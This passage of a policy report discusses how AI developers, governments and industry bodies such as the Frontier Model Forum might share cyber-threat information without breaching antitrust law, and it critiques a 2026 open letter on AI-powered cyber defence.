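The PHP Foundation found a good compromise. It kept the details private while it prepared the fix, then on the day of the release published a history that included its own mistakes. Gold Eagle could publish similar histories of closed cases, and regular figures on how many reports it received and how long repairs took, without exposing an unpatched system.

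### Can competitors talk to each other legally?

Competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly holding back products. Safety talks can come close to jointly holding back products. If three developers agree to delay their next models by two months, their customers lose two months of competition, whatever the reason for the delay. Even sharing release dates could help each company plan against the others.

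Threat information is safer to discuss. In the United States, the information-sharing act of 2015 already protects such exchanges, as long as Congress keeps extending it. But the act may not cover a warning that a new model has a dangerous ability if nobody has yet used that ability in an attack. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

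OpenAI seems less worried. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not need an antitrust exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI: lavora con Anthropic e Google su sicurezza AI* (2026). He is probably right if the three companies share only technical methods and reports of attacks. A joint decision about when to release models would be harder to defend.

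A government table can make such conversations safer because an official can set the agenda, keep a record and stop a discussion that drifts towards prices or release dates. But the official's presence does not make an unlawful agreement lawful, so the companies would be wise to get a written opinion from the competition authority first.

### What the industry does without a government table

The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed alternative. Its six members have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. If one company discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can warn the other five, whose engineers will understand the problem immediately. Meserole wants such channels to focus on a few useful warnings rather than a large number of them, which is sensible given what auditors found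 in the American automated system. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations.

The agreement leaves out the intelligence services that know who is attacking and the operators who have to install the fixes. Some developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, are not members.

Meserole's testimony also contains some evidence against relying on existing channels. He argued that Mythos should not have surprised anyone, because its abilities were roughly in line with a long trend. In early 2025 researchers had predicted that models would score 87% on a difficult software engineering test a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. Yet he said that policymakers had known relatively little about this trend. By then the Forum had existed for nearly three years. If its members had recognized the trend, their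 channels did not make policymakers aware of it, although some officials may not have listened.

The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google involve fewer companies and could move faster. They had been going on for several weeks by mid-September. It is unclear what the three have agreed on, or whether they would share it with smaller developers. An agreement among them could in practice become the industry standard without input from any government or infrastructure operator.

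The open letter of 27 August had far broader support. More than 100 companies and organisations signed it, according to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, security firms such as CrowdStrike, and the payment companies Visa and Mastercard. The signatories described a "defenders' window", a limited time in which organisations can use AI to repair old weaknesses before AI-driven attacks become more common. They made different requests of each group:

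- All organisations should make security an immediate priority for their leaders and fix their most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security companies should test their defences against frontier models and make AI tools available to critical infrastructure operators.
- Governments should coordinate across borders, pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and impose costs on attackers.
- AI developers should offer responsible access to models, along with funding, training and support, and keep autonomous systems traceable.

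The signatories of the August letter set no deadlines and pledged no money. Even Britain's modest Cyber Resilience Pledge has deadlines, and Anthropic backed Project Glasswing with usage credits. A water utility that read the letter would not learn whom to call, what help it could get or when. Several signatories sell the tools they want everyone to use. A government could still make the letter useful by inviting the developers that signed it and asking each how many utilities it will help, with which model and by what date.
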